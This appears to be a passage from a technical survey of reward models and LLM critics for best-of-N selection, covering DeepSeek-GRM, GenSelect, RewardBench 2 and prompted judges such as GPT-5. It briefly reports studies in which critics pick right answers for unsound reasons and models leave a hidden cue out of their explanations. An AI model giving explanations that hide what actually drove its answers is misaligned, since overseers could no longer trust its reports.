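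3. The team kept only the evaluations whose verdict matched the known label.
4. They fine-tuned small Gemma models to write these evaluations and verdicts without the reference solution.

The filter in step 3 is weak on its own. With only two possible verdicts, a guess passes half the time, so many of the evaluations that pass contain bad reasoning. The reference solution makes it easier to find the actual mistake, and critics trained on evaluations written with it were much better at selection. Training on several evaluations of each solution also helped, probably because it made the critic less likely to learn the errors in any one of them.

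At inference time the critic's score for a candidate y is the average probability of "Yes" over M sampled evaluations:

r(x, y) = (1/M) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the critic gives to "Yes" as its next word, after it has read the problem x and the candidate and has written its i-th evaluation. Take a made-up case with two candidates and M = 4:

| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Score |
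|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidate | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Wrong candidate | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The third evaluation alone would have selected the wrong candidate, but the average selects the correct one. Averaging reduces errors that vary from one evaluation to the next, but it can't help if every evaluation misses the same flaw.

With M = 32, a 9-billion-parameter critic raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. The same critic, which had trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on MATH competition problems from 28% to 44.6%. Its lead over a scalar verifier grew as the problems got harder, from 91.1% against 90.6% on elementary maths to 56.1% against 53.0% on college maths. This is good evidence that a critic can work on harder problems than it trained on, though all the problems were maths.

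### How DeepSeek-GRM writes and learns its evaluations

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a reward model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on Google's Gemma-2-27B. It is designed for prompts of any kind, including those with no right answer to check. The model reads the prompt and all the candidates together, then writes a set of principles (weighted criteria for that prompt), a critique that compares the candidates on them, and a score from 1 to 10 for each candidate.

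In one case, a student asked for a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies and metaphors. The model gave 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage, 20% to clarity and 20% to how engaging the response was. It scored the two responses 8 and 9, which matched the label's ranking. A scalar model with the same base and compatible training data ranked them the other way round.

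In the first of two training stages, an older DeepSeek model wrote three evaluations for each training example. The team kept the evaluations that gave the best response the highest score, and dropped examples where all three did so, because those were too easy. They also tried telling the model which response was best, but it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. This hint is less useful than Zhang and colleagues' reference solutions, because it reveals the verdict without showing how to reach it. The team fine-tuned Gemma on 186,000 of the resulting evaluations and about a million general instruction examples.

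The second stage was reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples, with the model writing four evaluations for each. An evaluation earned +1 if it gave the best response a higher score than every other response, and −1 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three of the four evaluations are right, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each right evaluation gets +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Training then makes the right evaluations more likely and the wrong one less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that example.

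The reward depends only on the scores, so a careless critique gets the same reward as a careful one if both lead to the right winner. RM-R1 and J1, two other families of models from 2025 that write critiques, are also trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts.

### Adding scores and filtering critiques

The DeepSeek system uses additional compute to sample several evaluations. It shuffles the candidates each time to reduce position bias, then adds up each candidate's scores. With 32 samples, the total ranges from 32 to 320, so it can separate two candidates that would often tie on a single score from 1 to 10.

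A second model, called the "meta reward model", then helps to remove poor evaluations. This scalar model takes the prompt, the responses and one evaluation, and predicts whether the evaluation favours the right response. The system keeps the half with the highest predictions and adds up only their scores.

Liu and colleagues show this on a coding problem with two JavaScript functions, where the first adds an extra term and the second is correct:

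| Evaluation | Wrong function | Correct function | Meta reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Sum | 20 | 27 | |

The first evaluation identified the real mistake in the incorrect function but also listed the correct function's formula as a mistake. The meta reward model gave that evaluation a very low score.

Average accuracy over four reward-model benchmarks rose with the number of evaluations:

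| Evaluations sampled | Adding all scores | Adding the better half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

These gains look larger than they are because the 67.9 comes from a single evaluation sampled with some randomness, which lowers the score. When the model took the most likely token at each step, a single evaluation scored 69.9. Compared with that score, using 32 evaluations added 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter.

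With 32 evaluations, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 on RewardBench, about the same as a 671-billion-parameter critic with one evaluation (88.4). But the team trained the larger critic on only 50,000 evaluations and without reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that more sampling can substitute for a larger model.

### Where the scalar model did better

The DeepSeek team trained a scalar model on the same base, Gemma-2-27B, and with all the compatible data:

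| Benchmark | Scalar model | Critic, one evaluation | Critic, 32 evaluations and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| PPE Preference | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |

Even with 32 evaluations, the critic did worse than the scalar model on PPE Correctness, where every problem has a right answer, so the chance to check an answer is probably not the main benefit of a critique. On the coding pairs in that benchmark, the critic scored 50.1%, no better than guessing, and the scalar model scored 68.8%. When Liu and colleagues gave the critic the correct answers, its score on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8 to 91.6, because it could then compare each response with an answer it often couldn't work out itself.

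The filter probably does more than remove badly written critiques. When the system kept only the top-ranked evaluation out of 32, the score on PPE Correctness rose to 65.2, close to the scalar model's 66.7, while the score on RMB dropped to 65.2. The filter is itself a scalar model trained to predict whether a verdict is correct, so some of its gain may come from how it rates the responses themselves.

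Better data has since raised scores on the best-of-N parts of RMB more than critiques did. DeepSeek-GRM with the filter scored 64.2 for helpfulness and 58.0 for harmlessness. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter V2 model, released three months later, scored 18 and 25 points higher, respectively.

In one of its smaller experiments, the DeepSeek team removed all the MATH data from the critic's training set. The critic's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs fell only from 83.8 to 82.5, but its accuracy on the hard chat pairs fell from 78.3 to 70.4. On the easy chat pairs, accuracy rose by two points. Training on maths seems to have helped the critic with close comparisons in general.

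### Choosing from the whole list

A critic can also read every candidate and name the best one without scoring them. This approach, called GenSelect, needs one evaluation for the whole list instead of one per candidate, and it lets the model compare two solutions at the step where they diverge. However, all the candidates have to fit into one prompt.

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to pick a correct solution from a list of candidates. For the maths version, they took 37,000 problems that the model itself got right less than half the time and built lists of 2 to 16 of its own solutions. At least one solution in each list was correct, but no more than half were, so picking at random would fail at least half the time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for naming a correct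 solution. They trained a separate version on coding problems, using unit tests to decide which programs were correct.

The results below come from choosing among eight responses generated by Qwen3-1.7B. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions with 30 problems each, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
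| None (one response) | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
| Majority voting | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | – |
| 1.7B, prompted only | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| 1.7B, trained on maths | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| 1.7B, trained on code | 57.1 | 44.6 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| 8B, prompted only | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| Pass@8 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

Training made the small selector almost as good at maths as a prompted model nearly five times its size. But it beat majority voting by less than two points on each AIME set, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. Its lead was large only on HMMT, where voting did no better than a single response. The pattern was the same with candidates from stronger models, which the selector had not seen in training. With candidates from Qwen3-8B, it led voting by about two points on each AIME set and six on HMMT, where it came within half a point of Pass@8.

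Training on maths transferred to code better than training on code transferred to maths. On LiveCodeBench, training on maths gave most of the benefit of training on code, and more than training on code when the candidates came from Qwen3-4B. Training on code helped about half as much as training on maths on AIME, and did not help at all on HMMT. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that unit tests give noisier labels than maths answers, and that judging code requires attention to more things. Training on either subject would also help a model learn to choose a candidate, which may explain part of the transfer. The untrained 1.7B model barely improved on picking at random, possibly because it had been trained so heavily to solve problems that it didn't properly follow the instruction to choose.

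The gains on code were small. The prompted 8B model's gain on LiveCodeBench was more than four points larger than that of either trained selector, so for code the size of the selector mattered more than the training.

### Whether the critique causes the better score

A critic differs from a scalar model in several ways, so a higher score doesn't prove that the critique helped. Zhang and colleagues came close to isolating its effect by also training a version of their verifier to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately. That version was only as good as a scalar verifier or slightly better, while the version that wrote a critique first made large gains. In maths, then, writing a critique does seem to help, although the critic had also learned from critiques based on reference solutions, which contain much more information than a yes/no label. DeepSeek-GRM's principles also helped, as its average score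 for a single evaluation fell from 69.9 to 67.5 without them.

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*. They trained a scalar model and a critic from the same 8-billion-parameter base model on the same 245,000 preference pairs, and tested both on 2,100 pairs of long responses to questions about videos. The scalar model chose the correct response 63.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the critic with a majority vote over eight evaluations and 52.3% with two. Some of the difference may be due to position bias, which the scalar model can't have because it scores each response separately. Even with eight evaluations, the critic chose the response in one position 22 percentage points more often than the response in the other. The comparison also isn't perfectly even, because the scalar model went through the training data three times and the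 critic only once.

Small models are often bad judges when they write out their judgments. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, prompted 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters to pick the best of four responses. Average accuracy was between 17% and 21%, depending on the format, which is below the 25% expected by chance. The same models reached 34.5% with a method that involves no critique. The model reads only the response and guesses the prompt, and the score is the word overlap between the guess and the real prompt.

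### Right verdicts with bad critiques

Critics also often reach the right verdict for reasons that human experts don't share. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measures this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences in writing. Among correct verdicts, the critique failed to match the annotator's main points 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. On maths problems, models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. A lucky guess is much more likely when choosing between two responses than when solving a maths problem, which has a huge number of possible answers. The measure is strict, since a critique can make a good point that the annotator left out.

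In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that two models can be equally accurate but give very different reasons. They split human annotators' explanations into separate points and counted how many of these each model's critique contained. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's critiques contained almost 50% fewer of the annotators' points.

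In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both o3 and o3-mini chose the right response. o3 noted that the other response broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini praised the chosen response for its emoji and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. A selector that relies on such a heading will fail when the heading is false. Wang and colleagues call making the right choice for poor reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model hiding its goals, which their test does not show.

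The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the reasons humans gave. Two human experts wouldn't list the same reasons either, so 100% is not a realistic target.

The strongest critics of 2026 are trained on the quality of the critique as well as the verdict. Wang and colleagues' critic lists its reasons in order of importance, and a wrong verdict gets zero reward. For a correct verdict, the reward is higher when the list contains more of the annotator's reasons and places them closer to the top. Suppose the annotator gave four reasons and the critic lists three. If its first and third reasons match the annotator's, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its first and second match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/2)/4, or 0.5.

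This critic scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs with objectively right answers. Training on verdicts alone lowered these scores by 3 and 7 points and made the critic's reasons less like the human ones. Critiques and verdicts therefore improved together, though here too the critic got extra information from the human explanations. Skywork's V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B had already averaged 92.8% on RM-Bench without writing critiques, although Wang and colleagues describe both of their critic's scores as the best so far.

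Human explanations are expensive, and most preference datasets don't have them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trains a second model to predict how closely a critique would match a human one, and uses its predictions where no human explanation exists. *Judging the Justification* (October 2026) doesn't use human explanations. It samples several judgements of each pair and ranks those with the right verdict above those with the wrong one. Among judgements with the same verdict, it prefers those whose critique better supports the verdict. It then trains the critic on these preferences.

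A critique that matches human reasons might not be what produced the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models used a hidden cue to reach an answer and then left the cue out of their explanations. A stronger test would be to change the critique and see whether the verdict changes.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Zhang and colleagues compared selectors on the same number of candidates, without counting the compute used to write the evaluations. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) counted it in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. If an evaluation is λ times as long as a solution, then generating S solutions and evaluating each of them V times with a model of the same size takes as much compute as generating S(1 + λV) solutions. In their main experiment, λ was 2 and V went up to 32. At that maximum, generating and evaluating one solution took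 as much compute as generating 65 solutions for majority voting.

The generator was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was a fine-tuned version of it. With the same number of MATH solutions, the critic easily beat voting. But it needed 8 times as much total computing as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The critic became worthwhile only because voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions.

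Critics made better use of computing on hard problems and with better models. On AIME 2024, whose problems were much harder than those the critic was trained on, it nearly doubled the accuracy of voting but used 256 times the computing. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that both solved and judged AIME 2025 problems, matching voting took 4 times the computing, and a gain of 2.5% took 16 times. To reach the same accuracy, the fine-tuned Llama critic needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computing of a prompted one.

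A small scalar verifier combined with voting is a stronger baseline for critique-writing models than voting alone. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a scalar verifier with 1.5 billion parameters and compared it with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter critic. Used alone on 32 candidates for each AIME 2025 problem, the scalar verifier got 60.8% right, against 66.6% for voting. Combining the two raised accuracy to 69.1%. For each distinct answer, the combined method averages the scores of the n solutions that reached it and subtracts a penalty for rarity, 0.5 × (ln N)/(n + 1), where N is the number of candidates. With 32 candidates, an answer that only one solution reached loses 0.87, and an answer that 15 solutions reached loses 0.11. On GPQA's science questions, the combined method got 65.6% right, against 63.5%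 for voting, even though the verifier had trained only on maths.

Scoring the 32 candidates with the small scalar verifier added 2% to the compute used to generate them. Evaluating each candidate once with Heimdall took more compute than generating all 32. When both methods also took votes into account, the scalar verifier was 15.3 points more accurate than Heimdall with about 14 minutes per problem on a single H100. Its lead fell to 2.8 points at about 16 minutes, and Heimdall was ahead beyond 22.5 minutes.

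## RewardBench 2: whether benchmark scores predict good selection

A developer looking for a selector can choose from well over a hundred reward models. The direct way to compare them is to sample candidate responses to the developer's own prompts, let each reward model choose one, and grade the choices. But grading needs known answers or human graders, and many tasks have neither. A benchmark avoids this step by using a fixed set of prompts and already labelled responses. Running RewardBench 2 on an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes, but the scores help the developer choose only if the models that score well also select well.

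### Why the first RewardBench stopped being useful

In March 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released *RewardBench*, the first benchmark for reward models. It has four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt has only two responses, so random guessing scores 50%. By October 2024, the first Skywork-Reward was already close to the maximum score.

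Liu and colleagues found that gains beyond about 80 on RewardBench also did not reliably carry over to newer benchmarks. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 95.0 on RewardBench, and Skywork's smallest V2 model, with 0.6 billion, scored 85.2. On the other six benchmarks, the smaller model had the higher average, 68.6 to 67.0.

Those benchmarks differ in what they count as the better response. PPE has two parts. PPE Preference uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, so it measures agreement with users' tastes. PPE Correctness uses problems with known answers from five existing tests, including MATH and the instruction-following test IFEval. RMB uses prompts from real chatbot conversations, but a language model decides which responses are better, so a high score means agreement with that judge.

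PPE Correctness has the most reliable labels, but developers also use the five benchmarks it draws on to evaluate finished language models. A developer who picks a reward model on MATH problems and then reports the system's MATH score is using the same benchmark for both selection and evaluation.

### Four responses instead of two

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *RewardBench 2* by using new prompts. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked a chatbot. The team also made sure that none of the prompts overlapped with 20 common tests of language models. In five of the six domains, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

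| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where they agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added rule, such as an emoji after every sentence | A program that checks the rule |
| Math | 183 | Correct answer | Majority voting, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or helps as appropriate | GPT-4o with written criteria, then people |
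| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Wrong responses answer an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Any one of several right answers | Written and checked by hand |

In one Focus example, the user asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three wrong responses are fluent essays on the bomb's effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. For the instruction-following domain, RewardBench 2 took all four responses to a prompt from the same language model. If the responses came from different models, a good one that broke the rule might be better than a poor one that followed it.

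The Factuality domain is probably easier than real selection. More than half of its items contain errors that a language model inserted on request. Reward models caught these more easily than the errors that language models make unprompted, which are the only kind in best-of-N.

The Ties domain uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" and scores a reward model on two conditions. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. If a model gives "red" 4.0, "green" 3.4 and "brown" 2.0, the gap is 1.4 and the spread is 0.6, so it meets both conditions. If "green" got 2.5 instead, the gap would be 0.5 and the spread 1.5, so the model would fail the second condition.

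Best-of-N doesn't need the second condition, because any right answer will do. The condition matters in reinforcement learning, where a strong preference for "red" could teach the generator to give no other answer. Checking it requires scores, which a judge that only names a winner doesn't produce. *VERA* (2026), a paper on training such judges, therefore warns against comparing its Ties results, or averages that include them, with published results.

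The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Reward models typically score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench.

### The ranking so far

Skywork's V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B leads Malik and colleagues' updated ranking with 84.1. Two versions of LMUnit, a judge from Contextual AI, follow with 82.1 and 80.5, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is fifth with 79.5. Where the V2 developers' own paper also lists a V2 model's score, the two scores differ by at most 0.2 points.

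The ranking changes from one domain to another. The Skywork model scores below the larger LMUnit on Factuality (84.6 to 87.2) and well below Gemini 2.5 Pro on Math (77.6 to 89.8). It is close to the maximum on Focus (98.4) and Safety (96.7). Most of the room for improvement is in instruction following, where it has the top score with only 66.3.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, part of a benchmark database, covers 188 models and marks the benchmark as not saturated. But few results have been published for the newest general models. In October 2026, *VERA* still used the 2025 scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 as reference points.

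### 113 reward models as selectors

To find out whether the scores predict selection, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among the same candidates. The generator was Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Ai2 had fine-tuned on example conversations. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests:

- GSM8K and MATH (maths)
- HumanEval+ (short programs, with more unit tests than the original HumanEval)
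- BigBenchHard (reasoning puzzles)
- IFEval (exact instructions)
- PopQA (factual questions)
- AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests)

The team treated each reward model's top-scoring candidates as the system's answers, graded them, and averaged the results over the seven tests. Across reward models, this average had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

Factuality scores best predicted selection overall. Math scores predicted selection especially well on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+, so a reward model that is good at checking maths tends to be good at choosing programs too. Focus and Ties scores predicted selection less well, which is unsurprising because none of the seven tests needs the skills they measure.

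Benchmark scores were worst at predicting selection results on IFEval and PopQA. Results on those two tests also correlated only weakly with results on the other five, and Malik and colleagues conclude that they depend on separate skills. The poor prediction for PopQA is odd, because it is the only purely factual test and the Factuality domain was the best predictor overall. Developers therefore can't rely on the Factuality score alone to choose a selector for factual questions.

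### Why 0.87 is probably too optimistic

A correlation depends on how different the models are. It is easy to predict that a terrible reward model will select worse than a good one, but developers choose among good ones. Malik and colleagues list separate scores for 17 reward models, which they also used for reinforcement learning. Six of them are shown here:

| Base model | Training data | RewardBench 2 | Selection | After reinforcement learning |
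|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and selection performance is 0.91 across all 17 models. It falls to 0.65 without the three controls, which no developer would consider using because they were deliberately trained on reversed labels.

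On the same 14 models, the first RewardBench has a correlation of only 0.43 with selection, so the new version looks like an improvement. However, PPE Correctness reaches 0.85 and PPE Preference 0.88. PPE Correctness has an advantage that PPE Preference does not, because it draws on MATH and IFEval, which are also among the selection tests. Fourteen closely related models are too few to show which benchmark is best, but the results suggest that 0.87 overstates how well RewardBench 2 separates reward models that are all reasonably good.

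The third and fourth rows of the table show how an average can mislead. The two models have the same base and training settings and differ only in their preference data. Using Skywork's data (from the first Skywork-Reward) instead of Tulu's raised the benchmark score by 5.6 points but lowered the selection score by 4.4. Skywork's data mainly helps with Focus and Safety, while Tulu's is better for Factuality. None of the seven selection tests is about safety. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, one of the benchmark's creators, advises developers to choose the best model for their domain instead of relying on a single overall score.

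The choice of generator also limits the result. Malik and colleagues tried stronger generators, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but so many of their 16 candidates were right that the choice of reward model made less difference. Selection results on one test also stopped predicting results on another, though this may be mostly noise, since a selector had less to gain. Either way, the evidence that one reward model can be a good selector across many tasks comes from a generator that was already weak in 2025. The experiment did not include harder tests, on which a strong generator would produce the same mix of right and wrong answers as the weak one. It also used at most 16 candidates, probably too few to reveal over-optimisation.

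Results on images and text are less encouraging. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* compares two scorers with almost the same accuracy on a general benchmark, 59.7% and 60.3%. On a different benchmark, the first scored 6.4 points lower than the second at spotting hallucinations and 6.6 points higher on reasoning. Across eight combinations of captioning and question answering, benchmark accuracy did not predict how much a scorer improved best-of-N. The paper concludes that the gain depends on the pool of candidates. The scorers' accuracies were all close to 60%, and this narrow range may again explain part of the failure to predict gains.

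### High scores and reinforcement learning

The last column of the table shows the results when Malik and colleagues used the reward models for training. They applied PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the reward models had a Tulu base and had learned from prompts like those used in the training run. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, yet all nine raised the generator's average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Low scores predicted poor results, since the three models with reversed labels did much worse, but above about 50 a higher score brought no further benefit.

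The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were also the three best selectors. When used as training rewards, however, they raised the generator's score to only 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share the Llama 3.1 8B base, so even a difference in later fine-tuning was enough to undermine training. Loosening the penalty that keeps the generator close to its starting point did not remove the gap. Two Tulu-based models trained only on Skywork's data, and therefore on different prompts, gave results in between (57.0 and 58.5).

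Malik and colleagues advise developers who want a reward model for reinforcement learning to train one from their own generator, using the top model's recipe, instead of downloading the top model. For selection, developers can use a reward model from a different family than their generator, as the three Llama-based models show.

In a related test on 977 prompts with responses from eight language models, reward models ranked the output of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. This bias could affect selection when the candidates come from several generators, but it has much less effect when they all come from one.

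Two later papers on generative reward models also find that accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model works as a reward in training. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on the HelpSteer3 dataset correlated at only 0.37 with the results of reinforcement learning, while a stricter score that also counts whether the critique is sound correlated at 0.95. The accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, so they varied too little to predict much. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares versions of one judge saved at different points in training, and the most accurate version was not necessarily the best reward.

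### Personal preferences

Rankings carry over especially poorly when the right choice depends on who is asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both responses highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the user's criteria, the responses written to meet them averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

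The reward models were given the question and the responses but not the criteria. The highest score in any of the three subjects was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash, which may have had an advantage because it had written the responses. When its prompt included the user's criteria and history, the same model scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the labels are clear and the task was hard because the models lacked information about the user.

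Ma and colleagues then had six scalar reward models choose among 16 candidate responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. A larger language model graded each choice against the user's criteria on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Selection score |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 |
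| Skywork V2, Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 |

InternLM2-1.8B was barely better than guessing on the benchmark but came second in selection. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two earlier benchmarks of personal preference. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will perform in use, and point out that each accuracy is measured on about a thousand pairs per subject. That makes the individual accuracies precise, but the correlation is calculated from only six models. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to occur by chance.

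Differences in candidate quality may explain part of the mismatch. Both responses in a benchmark pair are well written, whereas a generator with half a billion parameters produces many poor ones. A selector can gain a lot by avoiding the generator's worst candidates, even without any information about the user. All six reward models beat the generator's average without selection, which was 0.136.

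RewardBench 2 is no better a guide on this task. The three Skywork models score 84.1, 74.7 and 64.3 on it, in order of size, but they rank in the reverse order at selection, where the differences between them are tiny. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests selection on nine other personalised datasets by measuring how closely the chosen response matches a reference text. On one of the datasets with short texts, the response Skywork-Reward-V2 chose from 64 candidates matched the reference less closely than the first candidate did. A ranking model trained for personalisation improved with more candidates on all nine datasets, and with 64 it beat every general reward model on each.

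## GPT-5 as a prompted judge, compared with dedicated reward models

A developer who doesn't want to train or download a reward model can ask a general-purpose language model to score the candidates. Developers usually check such a judge by correlating its scores with trusted ratings of the same responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge can have an acceptable correlation and still be bad at choosing the best candidate.

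### Agreement overall and agreement within a prompt

Landesberg's main test has 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four candidate responses each. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. The judge, GPT-5 according to the paper, scored each response separately with a whole number from 0 to 100 and no explanation. The dataset already contained a reference score for every response.

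Across all responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Landesberg calculated the within-prompt figure by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, which leaves only the differences between responses to the same prompt.

A made-up example shows how far apart the two figures can be:

| | Reference | Judge |
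|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, response A | 0.90 | 90 |
| Easy prompt, response B | 0.80 | 95 |
| Hard prompt, response C | 0.40 | 40 |
| Hard prompt, response D | 0.30 | 45 |

The overall correlation is 0.96 because the judge gives high scores on the easy prompt and low scores on the hard one. But it picks the worse response for both prompts, so its within-prompt correlation is −1.

In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variation in reference scores was between prompts and only 19% was between candidates for the same prompt. The overall correlation therefore mostly measured how well the judge's scores tracked differences in answer quality between prompts, which does not help in choosing among four answers to one prompt.

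### Recovery and the cost of ties

Landesberg measures selection by recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best candidates − random picks),

where each term is an average quality over all prompts. Recovery is 100% if the judge always picks the best candidate and 0% if it does no better than chance. It also works for right and wrong answers, where the best possible average is Pass@K. The yes/no verifier in the worked example in the background section had 65.0% accuracy with eight candidates, so its recovery was (65.0 − 30.0)/(94.2 − 30.0), or 55%.

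The judge in the main test had a recovery of 21.0%. It picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

Many of its failures were ties. Suppose four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick is worth 0.74 on average, so perfect selection would gain about 0.16. If several candidates share the top score, the system picks among them at random:

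| Candidates with the judge's top score | Expected quality | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 only | 0.90 | 100% |
| 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.80 | 37% |
| All four | 0.74 | 0% |
| 0.70 only | 0.70 | −27% |

The judge gave equal scores to 66.5% of candidate pairs, whereas the reference scores tied on only 16.1%. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score 99% of the time. The judge used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. Landesberg calls this coarse scale a major bottleneck, but in the paper's own simulation, going from continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, which suggests that the number of levels matters little. The larger problem is probably that the judge gave most of the candidates for a prompt the same few scores.

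Averaging five scores per candidate reduced the share of prompts with tied top scores from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy by only three points. Rescaling the scores to match the reference doesn't help, because it leaves the candidates in the same order.

In an ideal case, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. If quality and the judge's errors both follow a bell curve and there are no ties, the judge's score is ρ × quality plus random noise, where ρ is the correlation. The candidate with the top score then has, on average, ρ times the advantage of the best candidate. Five other judges, which Landesberg tested on 500 of the prompts, came close to this:

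| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

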